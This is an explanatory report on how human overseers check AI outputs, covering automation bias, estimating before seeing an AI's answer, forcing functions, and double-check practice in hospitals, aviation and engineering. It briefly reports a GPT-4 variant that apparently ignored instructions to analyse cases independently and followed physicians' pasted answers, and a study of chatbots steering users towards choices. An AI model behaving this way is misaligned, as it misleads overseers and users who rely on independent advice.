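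Someone can be sure that a figure is wrong and still be unwilling to overrule it. They may lack the authority to change it, or fear blame if they are mistaken. None of these experiments measured willingness to overrule separately. To do so, researchers could ask overseers for a private judgement as well as an official decision. If a teacher privately thought an exercise deserved 8 but officially gave it 6, more training in grading would not help, because the teacher would need to know that the school would support the higher mark.

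## Should overseers make their own estimate before seeing the AI's answer?

Suppose an official writes down an estimate of 4,000 teachers before opening an AI-written report that gives 40,000. The report can't change the written estimate. An official who reads the report first may make a higher estimate, and a shift of even halfway toward the report's figure would hide most tenfold errors.

Committing to an estimate first carries the opposite risk. If the official misremembers the city's population as 100,000, they will write down an estimate of about 400 teachers. When the AI then correctly reports 4,000, they may look for reasons to defend their own number.

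Seeing the AI's answer first can also change how carefully people look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 study in *Radiology* in which the median reader found 71% of the cancers the AI missed when reading without AI, but 39% when reading with it. The readers also looked at the images less. Jeff Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026) reports that the test included 14 such mammograms, so the fall is equivalent to finding five or six cancers instead of ten.

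People also become less willing to admit they don't know once they have seen an AI's answer. In an experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake chose "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. An overseer who would otherwise have passed a question to a specialist may approve the AI's answer instead.

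### Radiologists who recorded a reading first

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether the order matters, using 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's predictions from the start. The other eight recorded a provisional reading of each X-ray before seeing the predictions, and could then revise their reading.

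The final diagnoses matched the AI on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. The gap is small partly because most findings were absent from most dogs. When the AI flagged a finding as present, radiologists who had seen the flag from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had read the X-ray first.

The best evidence that the flags influenced radiologists comes from borderline cases. The AI flagged a finding if it estimated its likelihood at 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 48% of the findings just above this cutoff and 20% of those just below it. In the other group, the figures were 40% and 25%. The likelihoods on the two sides of the cutoff were similar, so the flags probably caused much of the 28-point gap in the first group.

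The eight radiologists who had recorded a reading revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, equivalent to about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The final results suggest that they should have revised more, though they may have had good reasons not to. The AI matched an expert panel's majority verdict on 94% of findings, compared with 90% for these radiologists. They agreed with the AI on 89% of findings, so the AI must have been right in about two thirds of the remaining disagreements.

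On the findings that experts most easily agree on, seeing the AI's answer before reading the X-ray raised radiologists' accuracy from 94% to 96% when the AI was right and lowered it from 66% to 62% when the AI was wrong.

Suppose these percentages apply to 1,000 findings, 60 of which the AI gets wrong. Radiologists who recorded their own reading first would catch two or three more of the AI's errors, but they would also reject about 19 more of its correct answers. Recording a reading first would be worthwhile only if missing an AI error did about eight times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. This ratio is very uncertain because the study had only 19 participants.

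Recording a reading first didn't take extra time, as both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each X-ray. But radiologists who recorded a reading first were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which could leave useful disagreements uninvestigated.

Physicians in a later trial were more willing to change their answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either from the start or after answering alone. For the second group, the AI also compared its answers in writing with the physician's. After physicians read the comparison, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The veterinary radiologists had seen only flags and percentages, which may have given them less reason to reconsider.

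The physicians who consulted the AI first scored 85% overall, not significantly different from the 82% scored by those who answered first. The AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9%. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so these results mainly show that following a good AI usually helps. They provide little evidence about how many of the AI's errors physicians would catch.

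The trial also suggested that a person's answer can influence the AI's. Physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently first, but the transcripts suggested that it had not. An overseer who wants two independent answers should therefore keep their estimate out of the chat until the AI has given its own.

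### Wrong advice before and after a first reading

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study that Filippo Pesapane and colleagues published in European Radiology in 2026. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms in three phases at least a month apart. They worked first alone, then with an AI's recommendations, and finally with both recommendations and heatmaps, which highlight the parts of the image the AI relied on. Without telling the radiologists, the researchers shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale of how suspicious the image looks.

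In half of the altered cases, the radiologists saw the wrong recommendation before reading the mammogram, and they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). In the other half, they read the mammogram first, then changed a correct reading towards the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%).

These percentages measure different things, so their similarity doesn't mean that reading first makes almost no difference. The first may include wrong answers that radiologists would have chosen anyway, without seeing the AI's. The second counts only cases in which radiologists abandoned a right answer, but it divides them by all 180 cases, including any in which the first reading was already wrong. If 30 first readings were wrong, for example, the radiologists abandoned 61 of 150 correct ones, or 41%.

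A fairer comparison would count all wrong final decisions under each order and subtract the mistakes that the same radiologists made on those mammograms without AI.

The radiologists abandoned correct readings far more readily than the veterinary radiologists revised theirs. This may be partly because moving one category along a scale is a smaller change than reversing a yes-or-no diagnosis.

With heatmaps, the two rates fell to 17.8% and 17.2%. A heatmap may make a recommendation easier to check, because the radiologist can see whether the AI relied on the suspicious area. But the heatmaps came in the last phase, when the radiologists had already seen the mammograms twice and had worked with an AI that was often wrong. Either experience could have made them harder to mislead.

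When the AI's answer came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice 41.7% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the two most experienced. With only two people in each group, one unusually trusting radiologist could account for the difference. Half of the mammograms showed cancer, and the AI was wrong far more often than a working system would be, so these rates don't describe ordinary screening.

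### How people weigh their own estimate against another

Psychologists who study advice-taking ask people for an estimate, show them someone else's, and ask for a final answer. They measure how far people move with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If an official estimates 4,000 teachers, sees the AI's estimate of 40,000 and settles on 14,800, the weight is 10,800/36,000, or 0.3.

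That is about the average in earlier research, according to Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They add that a weight of 0.5 would generally be rational for well-intentioned advice that is independent of the person's own estimate. This benchmark assumes that both estimates are about equally accurate. If the errors are independent and neither estimate is biased, the best weight is

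s₁² / (s₁² + s₂²),

where s₁ is the typical size of the person's error and s₂ is that of the adviser's. An overseer with an s of 0.30 log units who consults an AI with an s of 0.10 should give the AI a weight of 0.9.

The formula works well for combining two roughly accurate numbers, but poorly for an overseer looking for gross errors. If the AI is usually almost exactly right and occasionally wrong by a factor of ten, a compromise rarely makes sense. For example, a compromise of 14,800 teachers is wrong whether the true number is 4,000 or 40,000.

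An average weight can also hide large differences between overseers. If three overseers out of ten adopt the AI's answer and seven ignore it, the average is 0.3, even though nobody chose an answer between their own and the AI's.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction. The AI improved their performance overall. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing an inaccurate prediction. Some of these reversals may have been ordinary variation, since people rarely give exactly the same estimate twice.

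The AI's prediction influenced experts' second estimates almost as much as their first estimates did. Under time pressure, its influence grew, and although wrong predictions did not overturn correct estimates more often, the resulting errors were larger. Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. The experts could see the prediction when they made their second estimate, so the study measures the AI's influence but cannot show whether committing to a fresh estimate would have reduced it.

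People are less likely to give up a first answer when they are confident in it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases, from 27 participants, in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. More confident participants were less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.58, which would reduce a 50% chance of switching to about 37%). The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for whether the participant and the AI were right, so correct first answers don't fully explain it.

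A first judgement can also affect how much people trust the AI. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists placed more trust in an AI's advice on prioritising patients, and accepted it more often, when it matched their own judgement. Agreement justifies this extra trust only if the two judgements are independent.

### Does making people think first reduce over-reliance?

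A cognitive forcing function is a feature of a task or software that makes people stop and think before they can accept an answer. Asking for their own estimate first is one example. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing functions with 199 online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time.

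Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then update their answer. Others had to wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. Comparison groups saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or worked without AI.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, participants who saw its suggestion from the start chose the same one 64% of the time. The forcing functions reduced this to 48% and raised how often participants chose the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People without any AI chose the right one 49% of the time, so wrong suggestions still made participants much less accurate, even with the forcing functions.

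Across all the meals, participants with forcing functions identified the right ingredient 57% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately. The participants with forcing functions must therefore have done somewhat worse when the AI was right. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing functions, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer making an estimate over waiting 30 seconds.

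People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others on the full task, which also involved choosing a good replacement. Users may also resist the extra effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects people to abandon systems that require it in routine work, though professionals in medicine or law may be more willing to tolerate them.

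Newer tests are less encouraging. In an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, another to imagine a key step failing, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The group that looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than the group that imagined a failure, but no group differed significantly from the control group. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, linked looking for assumptions to less accurate feedback than in the control group.

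All of these participants read the AI's draft before they had to reflect on it. The experiment casts doubt on the value of reflecting after seeing an answer, but it doesn't test the effect of estimating first.

Vejandla and colleagues' (2026) study of psychiatric decisions is more worrying because the stakes were higher. Its 373 participants judged patients' risk of violence with help from a biased AI. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Watchdog* that three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of the AI's bias, particularly among people who enjoy mental effort less.

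The wording of the advice may matter more in such cases. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When it only flagged information about the case, they kept to their original, unbiased decisions. People may therefore rely more on their own judgement when an AI presents evidence without recommending a decision.

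Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested warnings about chatbots that tried to steer users towards particular choices. The study had 150 participants in five groups. The control group, which saw no warnings, followed the chatbot's recommendations 71.7% of the time. Warnings during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either of the others. Requiring a written response therefore added no clear benefit, although resisting manipulation is a different task from noticing a wrong number.

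Software can also show only part of an answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments, with 264 and 210 people, on finding the shortest route through a network and correcting written text. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that they worked less well than showing the complete solution.

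### Four ways to arrange the check

An organisation can decide who makes an estimate, when they make it and whether they see the AI's answer.

| Procedure | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate then reveal | The overseer records an estimate, sees the AI's answer and decides | The overseer may defend a bad estimate |
| Reveal then estimate | The overseer sees the AI's answer, makes an estimate and decides | The answer may pull the estimate towards it |
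| Estimate without reveal | The overseer records an estimate, and software compares it with the AI's answer | A misunderstood question causes a false alarm |
| Second person | The overseer uses the AI, and a colleague who never sees its answer works out their own | It takes the time of two qualified people |

No experiment has compared all four on the same task, so the choice between them has to rest on their likely errors and costs.

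Estimating before seeing the AI's answer makes sense for a single important figure in a subject the overseer knows, such as a staffing total or an annual energy bill. The overseer should also write down a range, such as 2,000 to 8,000 teachers, so they can't widen it later to include the AI's answer. If the answer falls outside the range, they should recheck their own assumptions as well as the AI's. Estimating first helps little when people are close to guessing, as non-experts were on questions about law and surgery.

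For a long report, a contract or a computer program, overseers usually have to see the output first because they can't know what it will contain. They can still choose a few figures to check and estimate them from facts outside the document. Software could help by hiding the numbers until the overseer has made an estimate. For example, an overseer could see the label "primary-school teachers" next to a blank space and estimate the number before uncovering it. Estimating first matters much less if the AI provides a certificate that the overseer can check directly, such as the prime factors of a number.

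Hiding the AI's answers from the overseer throughout is most practical when there are many similar figures to check, such as monthly staffing totals for 200 towns. Software could flag any total that differs from the overseer's estimate by more than a factor of four, and someone else could investigate. Because the overseer never sees the AI's answers, they can't adjust their estimates to fit them.

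Xu and colleagues found some support for this approach. People who answered smaller parts of the questions without seeing the AI's answers did not show the same signs of over-reliance as those who saw its two most likely answers. But the quantity has to be defined precisely. If the AI counts full-time posts and the overseer counts everyone who teaches, including people who work one day a week, the software may flag a correct total.

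Asking a second person for an estimate is easiest to justify when a missed error could do serious harm, as with a drug dose or the load on a bridge. It also makes sense when the overseer has used the AI from the beginning and no longer has an independent view. The second person should start from the original records. If they calculate a dose from the AI's summary of a patient's file, and the summary gives the wrong body weight, their dose will match the AI's and both will be wrong.

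## How well does independent recalculation work in hospitals, aircraft and engineering?

Nurses, pilots and engineers checked each other's calculations long before they used AI. Many of their checks are full recalculations, which take more time and skill than a rough estimate. Their experience shows how many errors people can catch by recalculating, and how easily they can repeat the original mistake.

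### Two nurses and one dose

In an independent double-check, a second person works through the task without knowing the first person's result. The check is primed if the second person hears the result first, as when a nurse shows a colleague a syringe and asks, "Is this 5 milligrams?"

A randomised trial from March 2026 tested independent double-checks with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. They worked in pairs through 41 two-hour simulations, sometimes checking medicines alone and sometimes with their partner. In total, the nurses had 640 opportunities to catch errors the researchers had planted. The table shows how many they caught.

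| Nurses | One nurse checks | Independent double-check |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

The experienced nurses accounted for the overall improvement. The fall among early-career nurses could be due to chance. Double-checking took about five minutes longer per set of medicines.

If two nurses each caught 66.3% of errors and their misses were independent, together they would catch 1 − 0.337², or about 89%. The second nurse actually added only about half the improvement this predicts. By the same calculation, pairs of experienced nurses would catch 86%, not far above their actual result.

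The shortfall is probably due in part to errors that are hard for everyone to notice. The researchers also found signs of social loafing, in which people do less when they work in a group. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair. They may have relied on their partner to catch what they missed, or found it harder to concentrate with a colleague present. Lack of knowledge is a less likely explanation, since they did at least as well as the experienced nurses when working alone.

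Nurses on hospital wards may rarely do independent checks. In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses in a Sydney children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these, but nurses did one for only 36 (1.0%). They did a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for the other 231.

Among doses that the policy required to be double-checked, the observers recorded 72 errors per 100 doses that were double-checked and 71 per 100 that were not. These rates are high partly because they include departures from hospital policy and manufacturers' instructions, as well as wrong drugs and doses.

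This null result is almost no evidence about independent checks, because they made up only about 1% of the double-checks. Even if every independent check had prevented an error, the error rate among double-checked doses would have fallen by only about one per 100. The study is better evidence about primed checks, though nurses may have skipped the check on doses they considered simple. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the results were compatible with anything from double-checks cutting the odds of an error by a third to raising them by a fifth.

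For another 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask for a double-check. They asked for one on 416 doses, and nearly all of these checks were primed. Nurses made 29 errors per 100 doses with a check and 37 without. They may have been good at recognising when they needed help, and nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in general.

The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, which adds up to about 133 hours of nurses' time per day across the hospital. Nurses spent most of this time on a procedure that the policy did not allow.

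An earlier randomised trial in a simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), found that double-checks helped nurses identify more errors, though many still went unnoticed. Seven of 21 pairs who double-checked noticed a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with two of 22 pairs in the single-check group, a difference that could be due to chance. Double-checking was clearly better than single-checking at exposing a wrong vial, which nurses can spot by reading the label, without the arithmetic needed to notice a wrong dose.

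*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies and concluded that they did not provide enough evidence that double-checking reduces errors. Only three reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, and none measured harm to patients. The 2026 trial provides some of the missing evidence, but it was a simulation and did not measure harm either.

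Another simulation shows that nurses can match numbers carefully and still approve the wrong treatment. Ten chemotherapy nurses checked infusion pumps with an old checklist and a new one. The new one included a step for comparing the name and record number on the patient's armband with those on the medicine's label, and nurses using it caught 16 of 20 cases of mistaken identity, up from three of 20 with the old one. It also included a general reminder to stop and ask whether the order made sense, but with either checklist the nurses caught none of the prescriptions that were wrong for the patient.

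### Recalculating a radiotherapy plan

In radiotherapy, planning software works out how a machine should aim and shape its beams to give a tumour the prescribed dose. Intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT) also varies the strength of the radiation across each beam, which makes the full calculation too long to do by hand. Hospitals usually check each plan before treatment, either by measuring the radiation the machine produces or by recalculating the dose with a second program.

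The American Association of Physicists in Medicine has published guidance on the second method. In *Report of AAPM Task Group 219 on independent calculation-based dose/MU verification*, Zhu, Stathakis and colleagues call independent verification a mainstay of quality assurance in radiotherapy and treat second programs as one part of a wider set of checks.

*Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (Kry, 2018), a conference summary, compared recalculation with hospitals' own measurements on 337 cases. In each case, a hospital had planned and delivered treatment to a phantom, a dummy head and neck that records the dose it receives. The dose was unacceptable in 18 cases. The hospitals' measurements had flagged one of these (6%), while the recalculation flagged 13 (72%).

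With only 18 failures, the true detection rate for recalculation could be anywhere from about 47% to 90%, but even the low end is well above 27%, the top of the range for measurement. This comparison used common clinical criteria for flagging a plan. To check that the result did not depend on those criteria, Kry also compared the methods across all thresholds. For a randomly chosen pair of one unacceptable and one acceptable plan, recalculation ranks the unacceptable one as worse 79% of the time and measurement does so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

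Mistakes in the planning software's own calculations may explain much of the difference. *Treatment planning system calculation errors* (2017) reports that a recalculation system built to look for such mistakes found them in most of the failed phantom tests. *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation* warns that traditional measurements, usually made in blocks of plastic, may not be sensitive enough to detect many of them. The recalculation in Kry's comparison also used a generic description of each class of machine instead of the hospital's own, so any mistake in the hospital's description of its beam did not carry over into the second calculation.

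The recalculation still missed five of the 18 failures. The journal paper of the same title (2019) adds that neither method did well at detecting modest errors, where the phantom's results were poor but not bad enough to fail. A second program that starts from the same treatment plan can't detect whether a doctor has outlined the wrong part of the body. It also can't show whether the machine delivers what the plan specifies, because it never switches the machine on. Some hospitals therefore combine recalculation with the machine's own records of what it did.

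### A take-off weight 100 tonnes too low

Before take-off, pilots use the aircraft's weight to calculate how much engine thrust to use and the speed at which to raise the nose. In 2009, an Emirates crew taking off from Melbourne used the wrong weight, and the aircraft struck its tail and overran the runway, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011).

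The first officer entered the aircraft's weight into a laptop as 262.9 tonnes instead of 362.9. The laptop then calculated a speed too low for the aircraft to fly and a thrust setting that was also too low. When the first officer tried to lift off with 275 people on board, the tail struck the runway. The captain selected full thrust, and the aircraft left the ground beyond the end of the runway. It hit a light and several antennas before returning to land.

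The aircraft's flight computer had the right weight all along, and the crew's procedures gave them several chances to find the error by comparing two numbers.

- The captain and first officer should have compared the two weights aloud. They skipped this check, probably because the cockpit was busy and the first officer was talking to air traffic control.
- The first officer later read the correct weight from the flight computer, then looked at the 262.9 he had copied onto the flight plan. He first said 326.9, then 362.9. Thinking he had copied the number wrongly, he changed the 2 on the paper to a 3.
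- The final check compared a speed that depends mainly on weight. The laptop had given 225 knots and the flight computer gave 265, although the two should have been within 2 knots. The captain accepted the figure, possibly because both numbers ended in 5 and he expected any difference to be in the last digit.

The first officer knew roughly what the aircraft weighed. When he saw a number that didn't fit, he assumed the mistake was in his handwriting and did not look for its source, so a better estimate of the weight would not have helped him.

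The wrong weight also didn't look absurd. In the previous two months, the crew had flown aircraft with take-off weights from about 150 to 370 tonnes, and both pilots had flown this type at between 200 and 300 tonnes. They flew several types of aircraft, and the speeds and thrust settings varied with the weight, runway, weather and flap position. The pilots told investigators that the results had become "just numbers". The captain said the laptop's figures were always right in his experience.

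An error of 28% is also too small to catch with most rough estimates. The more precise overseer in the earlier model, whose estimates are typically off by a factor of two, would flag an error of this size only about 7% of the time. A pilot might have done better by considering the length of the flight. It was due to last more than 14 hours, so the aircraft needed a lot of fuel and should have been near the top of its weight range.

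After the accident, Emirates provided a second laptop so that each pilot could do the calculation independently. It also added a space on the flight plan for the speed used in the final check. Airbus developed software that compares the speeds pilots enter with limits based on the aircraft's weight, and warns them if the speeds are outside those limits. The ATSB suggested that pilots could enter the weight of the fuel and the weight of the aircraft without fuel, as well as the total, so that the laptop could check the addition.

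### When both pilots use the same wrong number

On 9 July 2024, a LATAM crew at Milan did two calculations but still used a weight about 100 tonnes too low. According to FlightGlobal, a training captain subtracted the taxi fuel in his head and got 228.8 tonnes instead of 328.4. He said the result aloud, and both pilots entered it into their own devices. The devices' results matched because both used the same wrong weight, and the Boeing 777's tail struck the runway during take-off.

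The pilots had the figures they needed for a quick check of the aircraft's weight. ANSV's *Accident Boeing B777-300ER, registration marks PT-MUG* (2026), the official Italian report, gives the weight without fuel as 219.5 tonnes. At 228.8 tonnes, the aircraft would have had only about 9 tonnes of fuel for a flight to São Paulo, but it had more than 109 tonnes. Adding 220 and 110 would have shown that the aircraft had to weigh about 330 tonnes.

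There were other signs of trouble. The devices gave 149 knots as the speed for raising the nose, which was about 30 knots too low. The flight computer could not find a valid take-off with the data it had, and showed a message that the speeds were unavailable. All three pilots in the cockpit noticed the message but could not explain it, and they took off anyway.

French investigators had described the same weakness after an Air France crew used a take-off weight that was 100 tonnes too low in Paris in 2015. AeroInside's *Air France B772 at Paris on May 22nd 2015* quotes their conclusion that simply saying a figure aloud can stop two calculations from being independent. The investigators also criticised the lack of any procedure for detecting gross errors.

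The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's proposal *Take-off performance parameters and position errors* (2025) lists 118 investigated cases from 1998 to 2023 in which crews used wrong take-off data or started from the wrong place. Eighteen were accidents, five of which killed a total of 283 people. In 31 cases, including 11 of the accidents, the crew had entered too low a take-off weight.

The list leaves out errors that crews corrected before take-off, so it can't show how often checks work. ATSB cites a 2004 study by Thomas, Petrilli and Dawson, who observed airline crews at work and found that they detected fewer than half of their own errors. Crew members found it easier to detect someone else's error, which supports using a second checker. Checklists and similar defences caught only 0.8% of errors.

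EASA concludes that better procedures and training have not significantly changed the trend. It proposes that some large aircraft carry systems that automatically warn pilots of take-off errors. Such a system could compare the data in the flight computer independently of what the captain said. It could still miss an error present in every source it used, such as a wrong cargo weight on the document the crew receives before departure.

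### The sinking of Sleipner A

In August 1991, the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian offshore platform, sank in a fjord while engineers were lowering it to fit the deck. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) traces the sinking to an internal wall that failed under about 65 metres of water pressure. The wall should have withstood 70 metres safely, and with the intended safety margin it should not have failed before 105. The total loss was about $700 million.

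The designers had used finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces on each. At the ends of the wall, the analysis underestimated the shear, the force that tends to make one part slide past another. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a NAFEMS exercise for engineers who use such software, puts the underestimate at about 45%.

NAFEMS also shows how to calculate the correct shear by hand. Its simplified wall is 5 metres wide and supported at both ends. At the planned depth, the calculation for a one-metre-high strip of wall is roughly as follows.

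1. Water pressure rises by about 10 kilonewtons per square metre for each metre of depth, so at 70 metres it is about 700.
2. The strip has an area of 5 square metres, so the water pushes on it with a force of 5 × 700 = 3,500 kilonewtons.
3. The strip is symmetrical, so each end carries half of the force, or 1,750 kilonewtons.

A computer analysis that was 45% too low would have given about 960. The hand calculation is precise enough to reveal an error that large, because the design specifies the width and depth, and the wall's symmetry determines the share each end carries. According to NAFEMS, the designers apparently never did this check.

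The hand calculation would have exposed the error in the software, but it might not have saved the platform, because the designers had also overestimated the strength of the wall. Collins and colleagues report that the designers' rules predicted failure at 120 metres of water, almost twice the real figure. An engineer who corrected the shear but kept those rules could still have concluded that the wall was strong enough. But a large mismatch between the hand calculation and the software at the ends of the wall would have given the designers a reason to look more closely at the reinforcement there. Making some of the steel bars half a metre longer would have let the wall withstand about 20 more metres of water.

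The software checked several thousand places in the structure under several hundred combinations of loads, and picked out the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. It did not pick the ends of these walls because it had underestimated the shear and overestimated the strength. The formal quality assurance procedures also missed the problem.

Correcting the software would have taken too long, so engineers designed the replacement with the hand-calculation methods used 20 years earlier. They had finished the design and built most of the structure before the new computer results arrived, and the replacement was ready to go to sea in 1993. Collins and colleagues conclude that engineers should always calculate the main design quantities by hand, however sophisticated the software.

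### What an effective recalculation needs

A second calculation needs separate inputs. Suppose a fifth of wrong doses come from a mistake in the patient's recorded weight, and each checker uses that record and catches 70% of the other errors. One checker then catches 56% of all errors. If the checkers miss errors independently of each other, two catch 73% and three catch 78%, but adding more can never raise the total above 80% because they all use the same recorded weight. Weighing the patient again could expose the errors that come from that record.

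A separate method helps when the error is in the calculation itself. The second radiotherapy program could catch mistakes in the planning software because it calculated the dose differently. Two engineers who both used the faulty rules for the strength of concrete would have agreed on a wrong answer for the Sleipner wall. Checking one AI system with another may have the same problem, since different models often make the same mistakes. The checker should also choose some of the figures to check without help from the system under review. An overseer who checks only the figures that an AI system marks as uncertain is in much the same position as the Sleipner engineers.

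The knowledge a checker needs depends on the check. Almost anyone can see that 262.9 and 362.9 are different, but judging whether a prescription suits a patient takes medical knowledge, and an instruction to think critically can't replace it. The checker also has to treat the check as their own responsibility. Recording the checker's result separately from the first person's might help, because the organisation could then see whether one of them was leaving the work to the other.

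The last requirement is a rule for what to do when the results disagree. It should state in advance how large a difference matters, who investigates it, and what has to wait until they have finished. The Melbourne crew had a limit of 2 knots, but nothing stopped the aircraft from leaving with a difference of 40. The rule should also forbid people to change a figure to make the results match before they know what caused the difference.

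When two results disagree, investigators often need a third source of evidence to find out which is wrong. In the radiotherapy study, the dose recorded inside the phantom showed which result was wrong. For an AI-written staffing report, investigators could check the payroll.

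## How can estimation skill be kept up when AI does the work?

An overseer can do a second calculation only while they still know how. Once an AI system writes every staffing report, an organisation has to set aside time for practice if it wants its overseers to keep that ability. Airlines and airport security services have faced the same problem for decades, but much of what they do is based on policy, with few measured results to support it.

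### Doing some of the work without AI

An official could write the staffing plan for one town in every twenty without AI. This would give the official practice in the whole task, including deciding which facts matter.

Manual flying is the closest existing model for keeping up estimation skill. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance for airlines from the US aviation regulator, notes that pilots on average fly by hand for only a small part of each flight, usually take-off and landing. It encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, when the captain judges that the weather, traffic and workload allow it. Manual flying here includes mental work, such as navigating without a moving map.

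The guidance advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The figure of one town in twenty is also a guess. The FAA cites accident and incident data as evidence that fading manual skills are a risk, but it does not report how much the risk falls when pilots do more manual flying. The guidance is not legally binding.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that employers should require practice without AI instead of relying on individuals' good intentions. It says that pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. This is true in training, but US guidance only encourages the practice on passenger flights.

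The main drawback of unaided practice is the time it takes. If a plan takes eight hours by hand and one hour to review, each unaided plan takes seven extra hours, so busy staff may skip the exercise or quietly use the AI. Exercises can also become too familiar. The FAA warns that pilots know some standard exercises so well that their results may not reflect their underlying skill, and it recommends adding unexpected situations. Similarly, an office that used the same town every year would learn little about its officials' skill.

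### Estimating a random sample

Rough estimates are a quicker form of practice. A team that reviews 200 AI outputs a day could pick ten of them (5%) at random and have someone estimate the main figure in each before seeing the AI's answer. At five minutes each, this would take 50 minutes a day. A colleague would later compare each estimate with a verified figure and record how far off it was. Random selection stops people from choosing only the figures they find easy.

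The team gets 50 scored estimates a week, enough to show who tends to guess too low and on which subjects. It gets much less practice at catching errors. If 2% of outputs contain a gross error, the 200 daily outputs will include four on average, but the daily sample of ten will include only one every five working days. More than a third of weeks will have none in the sample.

In a team of five, each person would encounter about ten gross errors a year this way. Someone who catches 70% of them on average would catch from four to nine in most years, so a manager could hardly tell whether that person's skill was declining.

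People may also be slower to object when errors are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for a target, such as a weapon in a bag. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (Hedges' g = −1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true effect may be more modest.

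Some of this caution is sensible when errors are rare, unless missing one does far more harm than a false alarm.

Feedback can add to the caution. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every item whether they had been right, probably because the feedback mostly confirmed that there was nothing to find. An overseer who hears "the AI was right" 49 times out of 50 might similarly learn not to object. A weekly summary might avoid this, but only one publication in the analysis had tested delayed feedback. Searching a picture also differs from judging a number, so these results may not apply to overseers who check estimates.

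### Adding planted errors

The team can get more practice by planting errors in some correct outputs. The table shows the effect of adding two planted errors to the ten sampled outputs each day.

| Each week | Random sample only | With two planted errors a day |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 50 | 60 |
| Time spent estimating | 4 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Gross errors in the sample | About 1 | About 11 |
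| Gross errors per person in a team of five | About 0.2 | About 2.2 |

Preparing the planted errors takes additional time.

Many airports use a similar system, called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray images of real passengers' bags, usually 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the software planted it. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the false image. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold.

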